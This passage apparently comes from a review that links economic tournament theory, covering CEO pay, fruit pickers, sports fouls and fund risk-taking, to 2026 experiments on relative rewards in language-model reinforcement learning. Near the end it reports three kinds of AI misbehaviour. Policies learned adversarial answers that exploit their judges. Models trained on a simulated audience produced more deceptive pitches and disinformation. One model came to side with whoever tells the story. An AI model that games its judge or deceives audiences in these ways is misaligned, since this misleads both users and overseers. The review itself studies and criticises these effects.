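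Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. One of their tests used 51 large American oil companies, whose profits rise and fall with the world price of oil. They estimated how much of each company's performance came from the oil price, then measured how CEO pay responded to that part alone. Pay rose about as much for a dollar of profit that came from luck as for any other dollar, whereas it would not have responded to luck at all if boards filtered out common shocks. Tests with exchange rates and industry averages gave similar results.

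Economists have proposed several explanations for this puzzle. Bertrand and Mullainathan blame weak boards, which let executives take credit for good times. In their data, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23% and 33%. Garvey and Milbourn (2006), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, found that executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck, which fits this explanation but also a rival one. Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, points out that an industry's boom improves its employees' offers from other companies. Companies may therefore raise pay with the industry to keep people from leaving, and in a slump they have fewer offers to match.

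Two further explanations concern how executives would behave if boards paid them by comparison. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argue that an executive who gains when competitors do badly may compete too aggressively, for example by cutting prices until the whole industry earns less. Hvide argues that executives would take more risk and work less. These may be sound reasons for boards to tolerate some pay for luck, but they do not explain why boards with a large shareholder tolerate less of it.

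### Fruit pickers who held back

Comparison between workers reduced output on a British fruit farm, though not through sabotage. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied 142 pickers there. At first, the farm set each day's rate per kilogram by dividing a fixed hourly sum by the average hourly amount picked per worker in a field, so the more the pickers picked as a group, the less they earned per kilogram. When the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate halfway through the season, the average picker's productivity rose by at least 50%.

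Suppose that under the first scheme 40 people each pick 5 kilograms an hour and the farm pays an average of £5 an hour, so a kilogram earns £1. If one of them picks an extra kilogram an hour, the rate falls to 99.5 pence. She earns 97 pence more, and each of the other 39 loses about 2.5 pence. Their losses add up to her gain because the farm pays out £200 an hour however much is picked. If pickers cared only about their own pay, they would hardly notice the difference between 97 pence and the full pound they would earn at a fixed rate of £1, and the switch should have changed little.

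Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the pickers held back because they took their colleagues' losses into account. Under the relative scheme, people picked less when more of their friends worked in the same field, but under the piece rate friends made no difference. Concern for friends does not fully explain the result, because pickers held back only when they could see one another, and not when tall, dense plants hid their neighbors. This suggests that they were cooperating and watching for anyone who stopped holding back, much as colluding contestants have to do.

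These pickers, unlike saboteurs, lowered their own output to protect other people's pay. Relative pay gave them, like any contestants, a selfish reason to hurt their colleagues, but their concern for one another, or fear of disapproval, worked in the opposite direction. In Gao and colleagues' formula for group training, the pickers' behaviour corresponds to a positive weight on other people's rewards, whereas GRPO and RLOO give those rewards a negative weight.

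This result is almost the opposite of what Agranov and Tergiman found in their experiment, where students worked hardest when the experimenters subtracted part of a rival's output. Those students faced changing opponents and had no friends to protect. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, groups that could chat cooperated as the pickers did, but their employer took part and they agreed to work hard. Whether a relative scheme raises or lowers output may therefore depend as much on the contestants' relationships as on the payment formula.

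### Refusing help and committing fouls

Direct evidence of sabotage at work is rare, because saboteurs hide what they do. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a Microsoft engineer's complaint about the company's former review system, which rated employees against each other. The engineer accused colleagues of openly sabotaging other people's work and of using subtler methods, such as withholding information. Such accounts show that sabotage happens but not how often, or whether it would be rarer under another system.

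A survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey comes closer to a test. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, it found that employees helped one another less when their own pay depended on relative performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat sabotage as the opposite of help and count the survey as evidence of sabotage, which may go too far. Someone competing for a promotion has a reason to spend more time on her own work, which leaves less time to help colleagues even if she wishes them well. The company may lose as much as it would from sabotage, but punishing saboteurs would not prevent that loss.

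Sport provides better records because referees note every foul. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, used a rule change in Spanish football as a natural experiment, since the researchers did not control the change and it altered incentives in some matches but not others. In 1995 the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earned one point and a loss none. The gap between winning and losing grew by half, and the gap between winning and drawing doubled. The same teams also played in a knockout cup, which the change did not affect. They could compare the change in the teams' league matches with the change in their cup matches, which removes trends that affected both.

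Teams attacked more after the change, as the league had hoped, but they also committed more fouls and did not score more goals. A team in the lead now lost two points instead of one if its opponent equalized, so leading teams defended more and scored less. This agrees with Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, where sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort. The league results are stronger evidence in one respect, because the clubs did not choose the new rule in response to their own behavior, whereas the employers in the experiment chose their own prizes.

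Competitors also sabotage less when it has a greater downside for them. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, compared judo world championships before and after a rule change that increased the downside of one kind of sabotage. They report that this kind became less common.

Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, examined who is most likely to resort to sabotage. They studied 765 matches in the top German football league between 2005 and 2008, using betting odds to identify the favorite. Favorites made a larger share of the successful tackles, and underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls. Prinz and colleagues argue that weaker teams foul more because they find it harder to gain an advantage through good play. But weaker teams probably also spend more of the match without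 the ball, and so have more chances to foul. The rule change in Spain avoids this problem because it lets researchers compare the same teams under different incentives.

### Trailing funds, drivers and weightlifters

Mutual funds charge fees in proportion to the money they manage, and investors put much of their new money into funds that have recently beaten the others. A manager whose fund trails at mid-year therefore has a reason to take more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* with 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They compared how much each fund's monthly returns varied before and after mid-year. The variation rose more among funds that had trailed than among those that had led.

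Each half of this comparison uses only a few monthly returns. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated it with daily returns and found no such pattern. He attributed the earlier result to a tendency for one day's return to resemble the next day's. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.2, for example, monthly volatility is about 21% higher than if the days were unrelated, even with the same daily volatility. A change in this correlation during the year can therefore look like a manager's decision to take more risk.

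Even daily volatility is an imperfect measure of tournament risk, because it includes market swings that affect every fund. A manager who wants to overtake rival funds has to hold different investments from theirs, so the relevant measure is how much the fund's returns differ from its rivals' returns.

Sport lets researchers observe some risky choices directly, including dangers that few experimenters could test in a laboratory. Frick and Simmons describe Grund and Gürtler's study of substitutions in the German football league in the 2003/04 season. Coaches of trailing teams replaced defenders with attackers, as theory predicts for underdogs, but on balance this hurt their teams because it raised the chance of conceding a goal more than the chance of scoring one. In American motor racing, Becker and Huselid found that a larger prize spread improved drivers' results up to a point and made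 races less safe.

Other evidence is weaker or points in the opposite direction. Bronars and Oettinger's estimates of risk-taking on the last holes of golf tournaments had the predicted sign but were not significant. In the skiing data, Babington and colleagues found that low-ranked men were about 5 percentage points more likely to complete a downhill race when Maier took part, and unranked men about 8 points. If completing a race indicates caution, these underdogs took less risk against a dominant rival. Babington and colleagues point out that skiers make practice runs before a downhill, so weaker skiers may also have learned from watching the better ones.

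Weightlifting separates risk from performance most clearly, because lifters have to announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A heavier weight could move them further up the ranking, but they are more likely to fail. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) could therefore measure both how much risk a lifter intended to take and whether the attempt succeeded. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. Those in the lead took less, as theory predicts, but so did those far behind. A lifter far down the ranking may gain little even from a successful gamble, since the large rewards go to the top few. Gambling when behind therefore seems worthwhile only while a prize is within reach.

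Genakos and Pagliero also found that weightlifters performed worse when they ranked near the top, although they had the most to gain there. In the Lazear–Rosen model, a larger gain from winning always leads to more effort and higher output. Pressure may have made the weightlifters perform worse even as they tried harder, which is how Orszag explained his golf results. Laboratory experiments with small prizes and no audience are unlikely to reveal this effect, and those in which subjects choose a number instead of doing a task cannot reveal it.

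## Training experiments that compare relative with absolute scores

Developers can isolate the effect of a reward scheme better than economists who study athletes and managers, because economists cannot rerun a season with different prizes. A developer can train two copies of one model on the same prompts and change only how a judge's opinions become rewards. Several teams did roughly this in 2026, and their results show whether a policy learns more when the judge compares its responses than when the judge scores each one alone.

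Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, already cancels the severity of a consistent judge that scores each response alone. The theory of shared noise therefore predicts that a direct comparison removes more noise only if the judge's severity changes from one call to the next. Suppose severity varies between calls with a variance of 4, and the judge also makes an error with a variance of 1 on each response. If the judge scores two responses in separate calls, the noise in their difference has a variance of 10. If it reads both in one call, the same severity applies to both and the variance falls to 2. With a consistent judge, the variance is 2 either way.

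### ArenaRL and responses of similar quality

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained a model to plan trips and write research reports with search tools, tasks that have no answer key. They argue that as a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become so similar that a judge scores them all within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and random errors then determine which response looks best. They had the judge score one group of responses repeatedly and found that the scores varied about as much between repeats as between responses.

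If the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, and both are normally distributed, the better of two responses gets the higher score 75% of the time. The true rate may have been lower, because the measured spread between responses already includes the errors. But the measurement covers a single query, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A developer can also reduce random errors without comparing responses, by averaging several scores for each one.

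ArenaRL replaces absolute scores with ranks. The judge rates two responses together, then rates them again in the reverse order to offset any preference for the one it reads first. The algorithm converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards and standardizes them as GRPO does. In a group of 16, first place always gets an advantage of 1.63 and last place −1.63, however similar the responses are. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the policy still takes a full-sized step in a random direction. Ranking therefore helps only if the judge is more accurate when comparing responses than when scoring them individually.

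Zhang and colleagues tested five tournament formats with groups of eight. Two of the formats use an anchor, the response the policy produces when it always chooses the most probable next word. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's win rate against stored answers from proprietary models on 250 travel queries.

| Format | How it ranks the responses | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
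| Round robin | Every response meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | Results against the anchor set the draw, then losers drop out | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | The draw is random, and two losses eliminate a response | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Responses with equal records meet in each round | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor only | Every other response meets the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
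| No reinforcement learning | | 0 | 16.4% |

Seeding keeps the best responses from eliminating each other early. Seeded single elimination used half as many comparisons as the round robin and came within 0.4 percentage points of it. The trained policies therefore performed about equally well, but this doesn't show that the two formats rank responses equally accurately. With 250 queries, chance alone can move a win rate by about 3 points, so the order of the top three formats is uncertain.

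In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on example solutions and then trained it by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-Max as the judge. With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on the travel queries, while GRPO with absolute scores stayed at the starting model's 16.4%. On research reports, ArenaRL reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%. These win rates count only the queries that a model answered. The starting model answered 32% of queries, the ArenaRL model 99% and the GRPO model 17%. On three public writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

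The methods differed in more than their use of comparison. GRPO's judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. This probably matters most for research reports, where models often ran out of space before answering, because a judge that reads the tool calls can penalize wasteful searches. ArenaRL also used more judge calls for each group of 16 responses. Its 30 comparisons, each made in both orders, require 60 calls, while GRPO needs 16 if its judge scores each response once.

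The evaluation has a related weakness, because Qwen3-Max was one of its two judges for the travel and research tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the automated evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, but the judge could favor ArenaRL in cases where they disagreed. The writing results are better evidence about the effect of comparison, since those tasks have no tool calls to inspect, though the extra judging could explain part of the gain.

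Doubling the group size from eight responses to 16 raised the win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. Noise reduction does not explain this large a gain either, because by the variance formula for a group average, doubling the group cuts the noise in a comparison with the other responses by only about 7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger groups helped because they are more likely to contain an excellent response from which the policy can learn.

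### The same judge and the same criteria

*Tournament-GRPO* gives a fairer comparison because every method used the same judge, prompts and criteria. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote eight long answers to each query. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each query in advance, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers.

In each tournament, the judge sees the answers in groups of two or four and picks half of each group as winners. Each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round. The tournament can be repeated with a new random draw, and an answer's reward is its total points. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research answers, after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained policy scored 32.1.

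| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One absolute score per answer, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| An absolute score for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| An absolute score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate against all seven other answers | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The headline result, an improvement of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, is the gap between the best tournament after two passes and the method that compares every pair. But GDPO, which uses absolute scores and normalizes the parts of the reward separately, did slightly better than that method. GDPO also beat GRPO with criterion scores by 9.5 points, a larger margin than the best tournament's lead over GDPO. How an algorithm combines absolute scores can therefore matter more than whether the judge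 compares responses.

Choosing the best of ten tournament settings also exaggerates the benefit, because each setting had only one training run and the results are noisy. With groups of four, the score after one pass was 50.0 with two repeats, 42.6 with three and 49.9 with four. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, so the drop at three is probably due to chance. The average score over all ten settings is only about one point above GDPO's after two passes.

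Extra judging does not explain the tournaments' results. A single tournament with groups of four takes three judge calls per query, and the policy trained this way scored 53.1 after two passes. Giving each answer one overall score takes eight calls, and scoring every criterion separately takes 40 to 56 calls. Each tournament call covers more text, but the three calls together cover only 12 answers.

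The training judge also graded Deep Research Bench, so a policy might have learned what that particular judge scores highly. When a different judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the models from the end of the first pass, four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while comparison of every pair scored 35.5 and GDPO scored 33.5. The advantage of comparison did not depend on the training judge, at least at that stage, before GDPO had caught up. The gap was smaller on a separate health benchmark, where tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5 and the absolute methods between 48.2 and 50.6.

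### Comparing solutions that are all right or all wrong

In mathematics, evaluation can use correct answers instead of a judge. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct on problems with known answers, using groups of eight solutions. If a group contained both right and wrong solutions, they rewarded correctness. If all eight were right or all were wrong, these rewards gave the policy nothing to learn from, so they used another model, DeepSeekMath-V2, to compare the solutions in pairs.

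They then tested the trained models on four sets of competition problems, a science test and a programming test. Training on correctness alone gave an average of 46.3. Adding absolute scores from the judge in the tied groups raised it to 51.3, and a round robin in those groups raised it to 53.5. A version that takes less compute, which compares each new solution with the current best, worst and median and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, gave an average of 53.9.

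Five points of the round robin's 7.2-point gain therefore required no comparison. The remaining 2.2 points are the closest estimate in these experiments of what comparison adds under otherwise similar training, but they may have other causes. The round robin used 28 judge calls per tied group, while absolute scoring used eight. The absolute judge could choose only among "completely correct", "minor errors" and "incorrect", so it probably often gave every solution in a tied group the same grade. The comparison judge, by contrast, was explicitly asked about the quality of the reasoning. A finer scale for reasoning might have closed some of the gap.

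Zhou and colleagues also used the judge on every group, tied or not. The model trained on comparisons then averaged 51.6 and the one trained on absolute scores averaged 47.3, but the latter wrote much shorter solutions, so the two results are hard to compare.

Shared noise explains little of the gain in tied groups, because the correctness scores are identical and there is no noise for a comparison to remove. The judge helps by adding information about the reasoning, though not all of it is useful. In one counting problem, the right answer was 27, and the judge preferred a solution that answered 20 over one that answered 41, partly because 20 was closer. A closer wrong answer to a counting problem need not come from better reasoning, and the solution that answered 20 relied on a false pattern.

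Deliberately wrong solutions can also provide contrast. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. With ordinary GRPO, the smaller model averaged 28.9 over eight tests and the larger averaged 38.7. Having each model deliberately write two wrong solutions for every group of eight raised those averages to 31.5 and 41.2. Adding a judge's score for reasoning quality instead raised the smaller model's average by about a point and slightly lowered the larger model's.

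### Elo-Evolve and the claim of 4.5 times less noise

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing its responses with stored answers from Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. They used Elo ratings, as used in chess, to favor opponents of similar strength. A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge, Qwen3-14B, preferred it to the opponent's answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge compared every response in a group with the same stored answer, which acted as a fixed standard, so the experiment provides little evidence about comparing a model's own samples with one another.

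After 500 steps, Elo-Evolve won 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, while training on absolute scores won 49.0%. Adjusted for response length, the figures were 38.0% and 37.4%. On the length-adjusted measure, absolute scoring beat all three of the main runs that trained against a single fixed opponent, which reached between 34.3% and 35.8%. The results therefore don't consistently support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that pairwise training beats absolute scoring even with one fixed opponent.

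The comparison is also unequal because the absolute scores came from a different reward model, WorldPM, and only the pairwise runs penalized responses that were over 300 words longer than the opponent's. Zhao and colleagues stored the answers of the opponent, Qwen3-8B, before training, so it could not get worse. They nevertheless attribute a late drop on another test, MT-Bench, to a decline in the opponent, but the falling scores they cite are those of the policy they trained against it.

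The claim that comparison is 4.5 times less noisy comes from a separate test of the judge. Experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-14B scored the same pieces and compared pairs of them. When the experts' rating rose by one point, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 on average, with a residual standard deviation of 0.707. Zhao and colleagues convert this to noise on the experts' scale:

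√2 · 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

The factor √2 appears because ranking two pieces uses two scores. In direct comparisons of pieces one point apart, the judge agreed with the experts 55.1% of the time, which corresponds to noise of 7.85. Dividing the unrounded 35.65 by 7.85 gives the factor of 4.5.

The factor makes a small difference look large. Under the same normal model, separate scores with noise of 35.65 would rank such a pair correctly 51.1% of the time, so direct comparison raises accuracy from 51% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The estimate is also unstable because it divides by a slope close to zero. The experts' ratings explain only 0.3% of the variation in the judge's scores, which puts the slope less than two standard errors from zero, and the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 upward. The factor also depends on the pairs used. It falls to 1.4 for pieces four points apart,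 which the judge ranked correctly only 56.2% of the time. The test suggests that this judge is slightly better at comparing pieces than at scoring them, but poor at both.

### Shared standards and extra context

A judge that reads two responses together applies the same standard to both, but it also has more context, because one response may reveal an error in the other.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gives a clear example of shared noise. Judges and reward models scored answers systematically higher in some languages than in others, but ranked the better answer above the worse one about as often in each language. The study counted a pair as correct when the accepted answer scored at least as high as the rejected one, so subtracting one absolute score from the other was enough to remove the shift. GRPO also removes it when all the responses in a group are in one language.

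The benefit of context is harder to isolate. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compares two reward models for images of vehicles in generated driving scenes, both built on the same frozen image network. The model that examined two images together predicted preferences correctly in 95% of test cases, compared with 91% for the model that scored each image alone. A judge can also have this context without comparing responses in pairs. In *AffectOmni* (2026), the judge reads the whole group of responses in one call and scores each one. To separate the effect of context from that of comparison, a developer could train one policy on these scores and another on ranks from the same judge reading the same groups. None of the four main experiments includes that test.

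Some results fit the earlier prediction that less noise speeds up learning but hardly changes the final result. In *Tournament-GRPO*, comparing every pair led GDPO by 5.6 points after one pass, but the methods were level after the second. In *Elo-Evolve*, the main fixed-opponent runs were 3 to 5 points ahead of absolute scoring after 100 steps and behind it after 300, though the different reward models make this weaker evidence. Noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the *ArenaRL* results, because training on absolute scores brought no improvement on travel planning and the two judges saw different material.

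### When comparison misleads the judge

Comparing responses does not always make a judge more accurate. In a preregistered test, Yu had language models judge simulated landings by scoring each one, ranking a group, or comparing two. When one craft had crashed and the other had not, the rankings were essentially always right. When the true rewards were nearly equal, which is where Zhang and colleagues expect comparison to help most, all three formats were close to chance.

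A judge that has to choose between equally good responses may choose by style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests this with pairs of equal quality in which one response has a distracting feature, such as a more assertive tone. Judges that compared the two responses rarely declared a tie, even when allowed to, and tended to prefer the one with the distracting feature. Judges that scored each response separately often gave both the same score. Comparing responses does not cancel this preference, and a forced choice can turn even a slight preference into a full win. *Tournament-GRPO* forces such choices by requiring a fixed number of winners, whereas *Reasoning Arena* allows ties.

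Other studies disagree about which format is better. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes the high variance of separate scores as an advantage for reinforcement learning, while Zhang and colleagues criticize such scores for varying too little. The answer may depend on the judge, and variation helps only if it reflects differences in quality. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites experiments in which training a reward model on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality. It also cites an earlier study of Atari games in which neither approach was consistently better.

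Comparing responses also does not stop a policy from exploiting its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with judges that reason before giving a verdict. Whether the judge scored single responses or compared pairs, the policy learned to write adversarial answers that scored highly on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that another language model grades. A high score from a judge not used in training can therefore still reflect tricks that work on many judges. Training the policy with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long with the same computing resources.

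## Training experiments on rivalry, diversity and risk in model outputs

Experiments on answer quality cannot show whether comparison also has the harmful effects that economists predict. Trained models do show some unwelcome changes, including repetitive answers, false claims and overconfident forecasts. But rivalry between responses is only one possible cause, and most of the experiments lacked the control needed to rule out the others.

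### Answers that compete with their groupmates

Gao and colleagues predicted that GRPO would work against rewards for variety, because it gives a response's effect on its groupmates a negative weight. They fixed their predictions before each experiment. In the first, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice prompts with a single letter, so they could read its whole policy from its probabilities for the four letters. The experiment used the same option qualities and the same bonus for differing from groupmates as the earlier example with four answers.

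The theory gives an exact end point for 12 of the training runs. In all 12, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities of the four options added up to at most 0.018. With two responses per group, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even when the bonus was five times as large. In groups of four, it gave the best option 88%, compared with 53% for Team-GRPO, which credits each response with what it adds to the group. Tripling GRPO's bonus, the factor the theory gives for groups of four, lowered this to 54%. The model, prompts and qualities stayed the same, so these runs isolate the effect of the weight on groupmates' rewards.

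The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, ideally with as much variation as that country's opinions. Each response's reward was twice the share of people in the country who gave the same answer, minus the fraction of the other responses in its group that gave that answer. A policy gets the highest average reward by matching the survey's distribution of answers exactly.

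With GRPO and groups of two, the penalty for repetition cancels out, as does a diversity bonus, so the policy moves toward the majority answer. The table shows where each method should end up on a question where people's answers split 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent. The last column gives the error on 510 questions not used in training, measured as the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and people's.

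| Update | Predicted shares of the four answers (%) | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.20 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 72.5, 27.5, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 67.5, 32.5, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| No group baseline | 63, 33, 3, 0 | 0.13 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.08 |

After GRPO training with groups of two, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test items. Its answers were much further from human opinion than before training. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, and the error was then 0.51. Across 13 settings, the predicted and measured shares of the most common answer correlated at 0.995, although the measured shares were on average 5 percentage points lower.

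The run without a group baseline separates two possible causes of the higher error. Ignoring a response's effect on its groupmates raised the error from 0.08 to 0.13, while GRPO's negative weight raised it to 0.49. Every method used the same reward and the same number of samples per step, so rivalry created by the baseline accounts for most of the increase in error in groups of two. GRPO also moved the model further from its starting point, but Team-GRPO's error was still about 0.2 lower when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal distances from that point.

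### Variety in open-ended answers

Most prompts have no survey results for a model's answers to match. NoveltyBench measures variety by taking ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counting how many differ in substance. Its utility score adds up the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with less weight on later answers. Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. The reward was an answer's quality multiplied by 1 + λD, where D is its average difference from the other answers in its group.

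| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2, λ = 0.25 | 3.10 | 3.80 | 9.12 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2, λ = 0.25 | 3.18 | 3.84 | 9.09 |
| GRPO, K = 2, λ = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2, λ = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8, λ = 2 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8, λ = 2 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

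With the larger bonus and groups of two, the model gave fewer distinct answers after GRPO training than before it. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, it answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the model trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes. As the theory predicts, raising λ from 0.25 to 2 reduced variety under GRPO and increased it under Team-GRPO.

With the small bonus, both methods reduced the number of distinct answers from 4.33 to about 3.1. Rivalry cannot explain that loss, because Team-GRPO gives no negative weight to groupmates' rewards. A policy trained mainly for quality concentrates on the answers that score well, whether or not its responses compete. A fall in variety alone is therefore weak evidence of a tournament effect, and the gap between the two methods when the bonus is large is better evidence.

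Team-GRPO's advantage in utility is clear but not precisely measured. With three runs per method, its confidence interval in groups of two is 0.5 to 1.8. The training reward and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family of reward models, so Gao and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge responses to 100 of the prompts. Its judgments also showed more variety and higher utility under Team-GRPO, though the utility gap in groups of eight was only 0.26 on Claude's scale.

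All these experiments use one model, and none includes a KL penalty, which would have kept the variety of the policy's outputs closer to its original level. They also use each batch for a single update, whereas many developers reuse batches. In simulations with four possible answers, making eight updates per batch concentrated every method's answers slightly more. The shift was at most 0.074, while the end points of GRPO and Team-GRPO were at least 0.5 apart.

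These results do not carry over to training on within-group win rates alone, where GRPO's baseline changes only the step size.

### A model that judges its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a reward close to a pure win rate. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma-4 to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. For each dilemma, a logic solver had confirmed that no action could fulfil both duties. The model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The algorithm estimated each argument's strength from these results, subtracted a length penalty and computed RLOO advantages.

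De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped that better arguments would lead to better moral judgments. They tested the model on scenarios, advice requests and fables that were not used in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
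| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and direct, but its judgments did not improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this combination "decisive but pliable". The model reaches a firm verdict but takes its premises from the user, and it often sides with whichever party to a quarrel is speaking. The figures for framing are uncertain because the model scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model that took no part in the training flagged 54.3% of the original replies, where the model itself had flagged 5.2%, but the share it flagged also rose, by 4.3 percentage points.

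The judge's preferences explain much of the change in style. Words such as "must" and "should" increased more than any other feature, and the judge also rewarded them most. An absolute score from the same judge might have had the same effect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with invented dilemmas, and again with rewards that also shaped the model's private reasoning, and found the same pattern both times. But all three runs used the same self-judged tournament, with one run per setting, so they do not isolate the effect of comparison.

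One result suggests that a model can both give firm verdicts and accept the user's framing without a tournament. When the researchers put four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

The model judged pairs of its own arguments, and training rewarded the arguments rather than the verdicts. Training therefore gave it no incentive to judge unfairly, unlike the students who underrated each other's envelopes. Its judging still changed, because the same parameters produce the arguments and the verdicts. The share of human-written argument pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. When it did decide, it agreed with human ratings about as often as before. If it also left more pairs of its own arguments undecided, the tournaments became less informative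 as training went on.

Relative scoring allowed **longer answers**, though it did not cause them. The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The length penalty cancelled the judge's preference for length within each group of eight arguments, but it applied only to arguments that were longer than their groupmates. If all eight grew by the same amount, the penalty did not change. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the rewarded style takes more words, and that training only the visible answer also contributed. When the rewards shaped the private reasoning as well, answers grew by 17% instead of 38%. A fixed word limit would have stopped the growth in either case.

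### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two texts for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the text they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the text the majority chose, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content.

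Such content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point. The share of Qwen's posts containing figures that were not in the news story rose from 1.7% to 4.8% when training included the comments, but Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou argue that models become less honest as they gain competitive success, but some of their figures don't fit this claim well. Their summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from a Llama model trained only on winning texts and the second from one trained on the comments as well. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Some large percentage increases also start from very few cases. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its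 win rate against the untrained model improved by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the additional misleading pitches came with almost no extra sales.

Both texts in a pair came from one model and promoted the same product or candidate. The instructions asked the model to stay faithful to the facts and did not mention a rival. Some trained models added attacks on "the radical progressive left" to their campaign statements, but these attacks could not discredit the competing statement, because it spoke for the same candidate. Similarly, a false claim about a phone case makes the text that contains it more attractive without changing the other text. Neither behavior is sabotage in the sense of lowering a rival's output.

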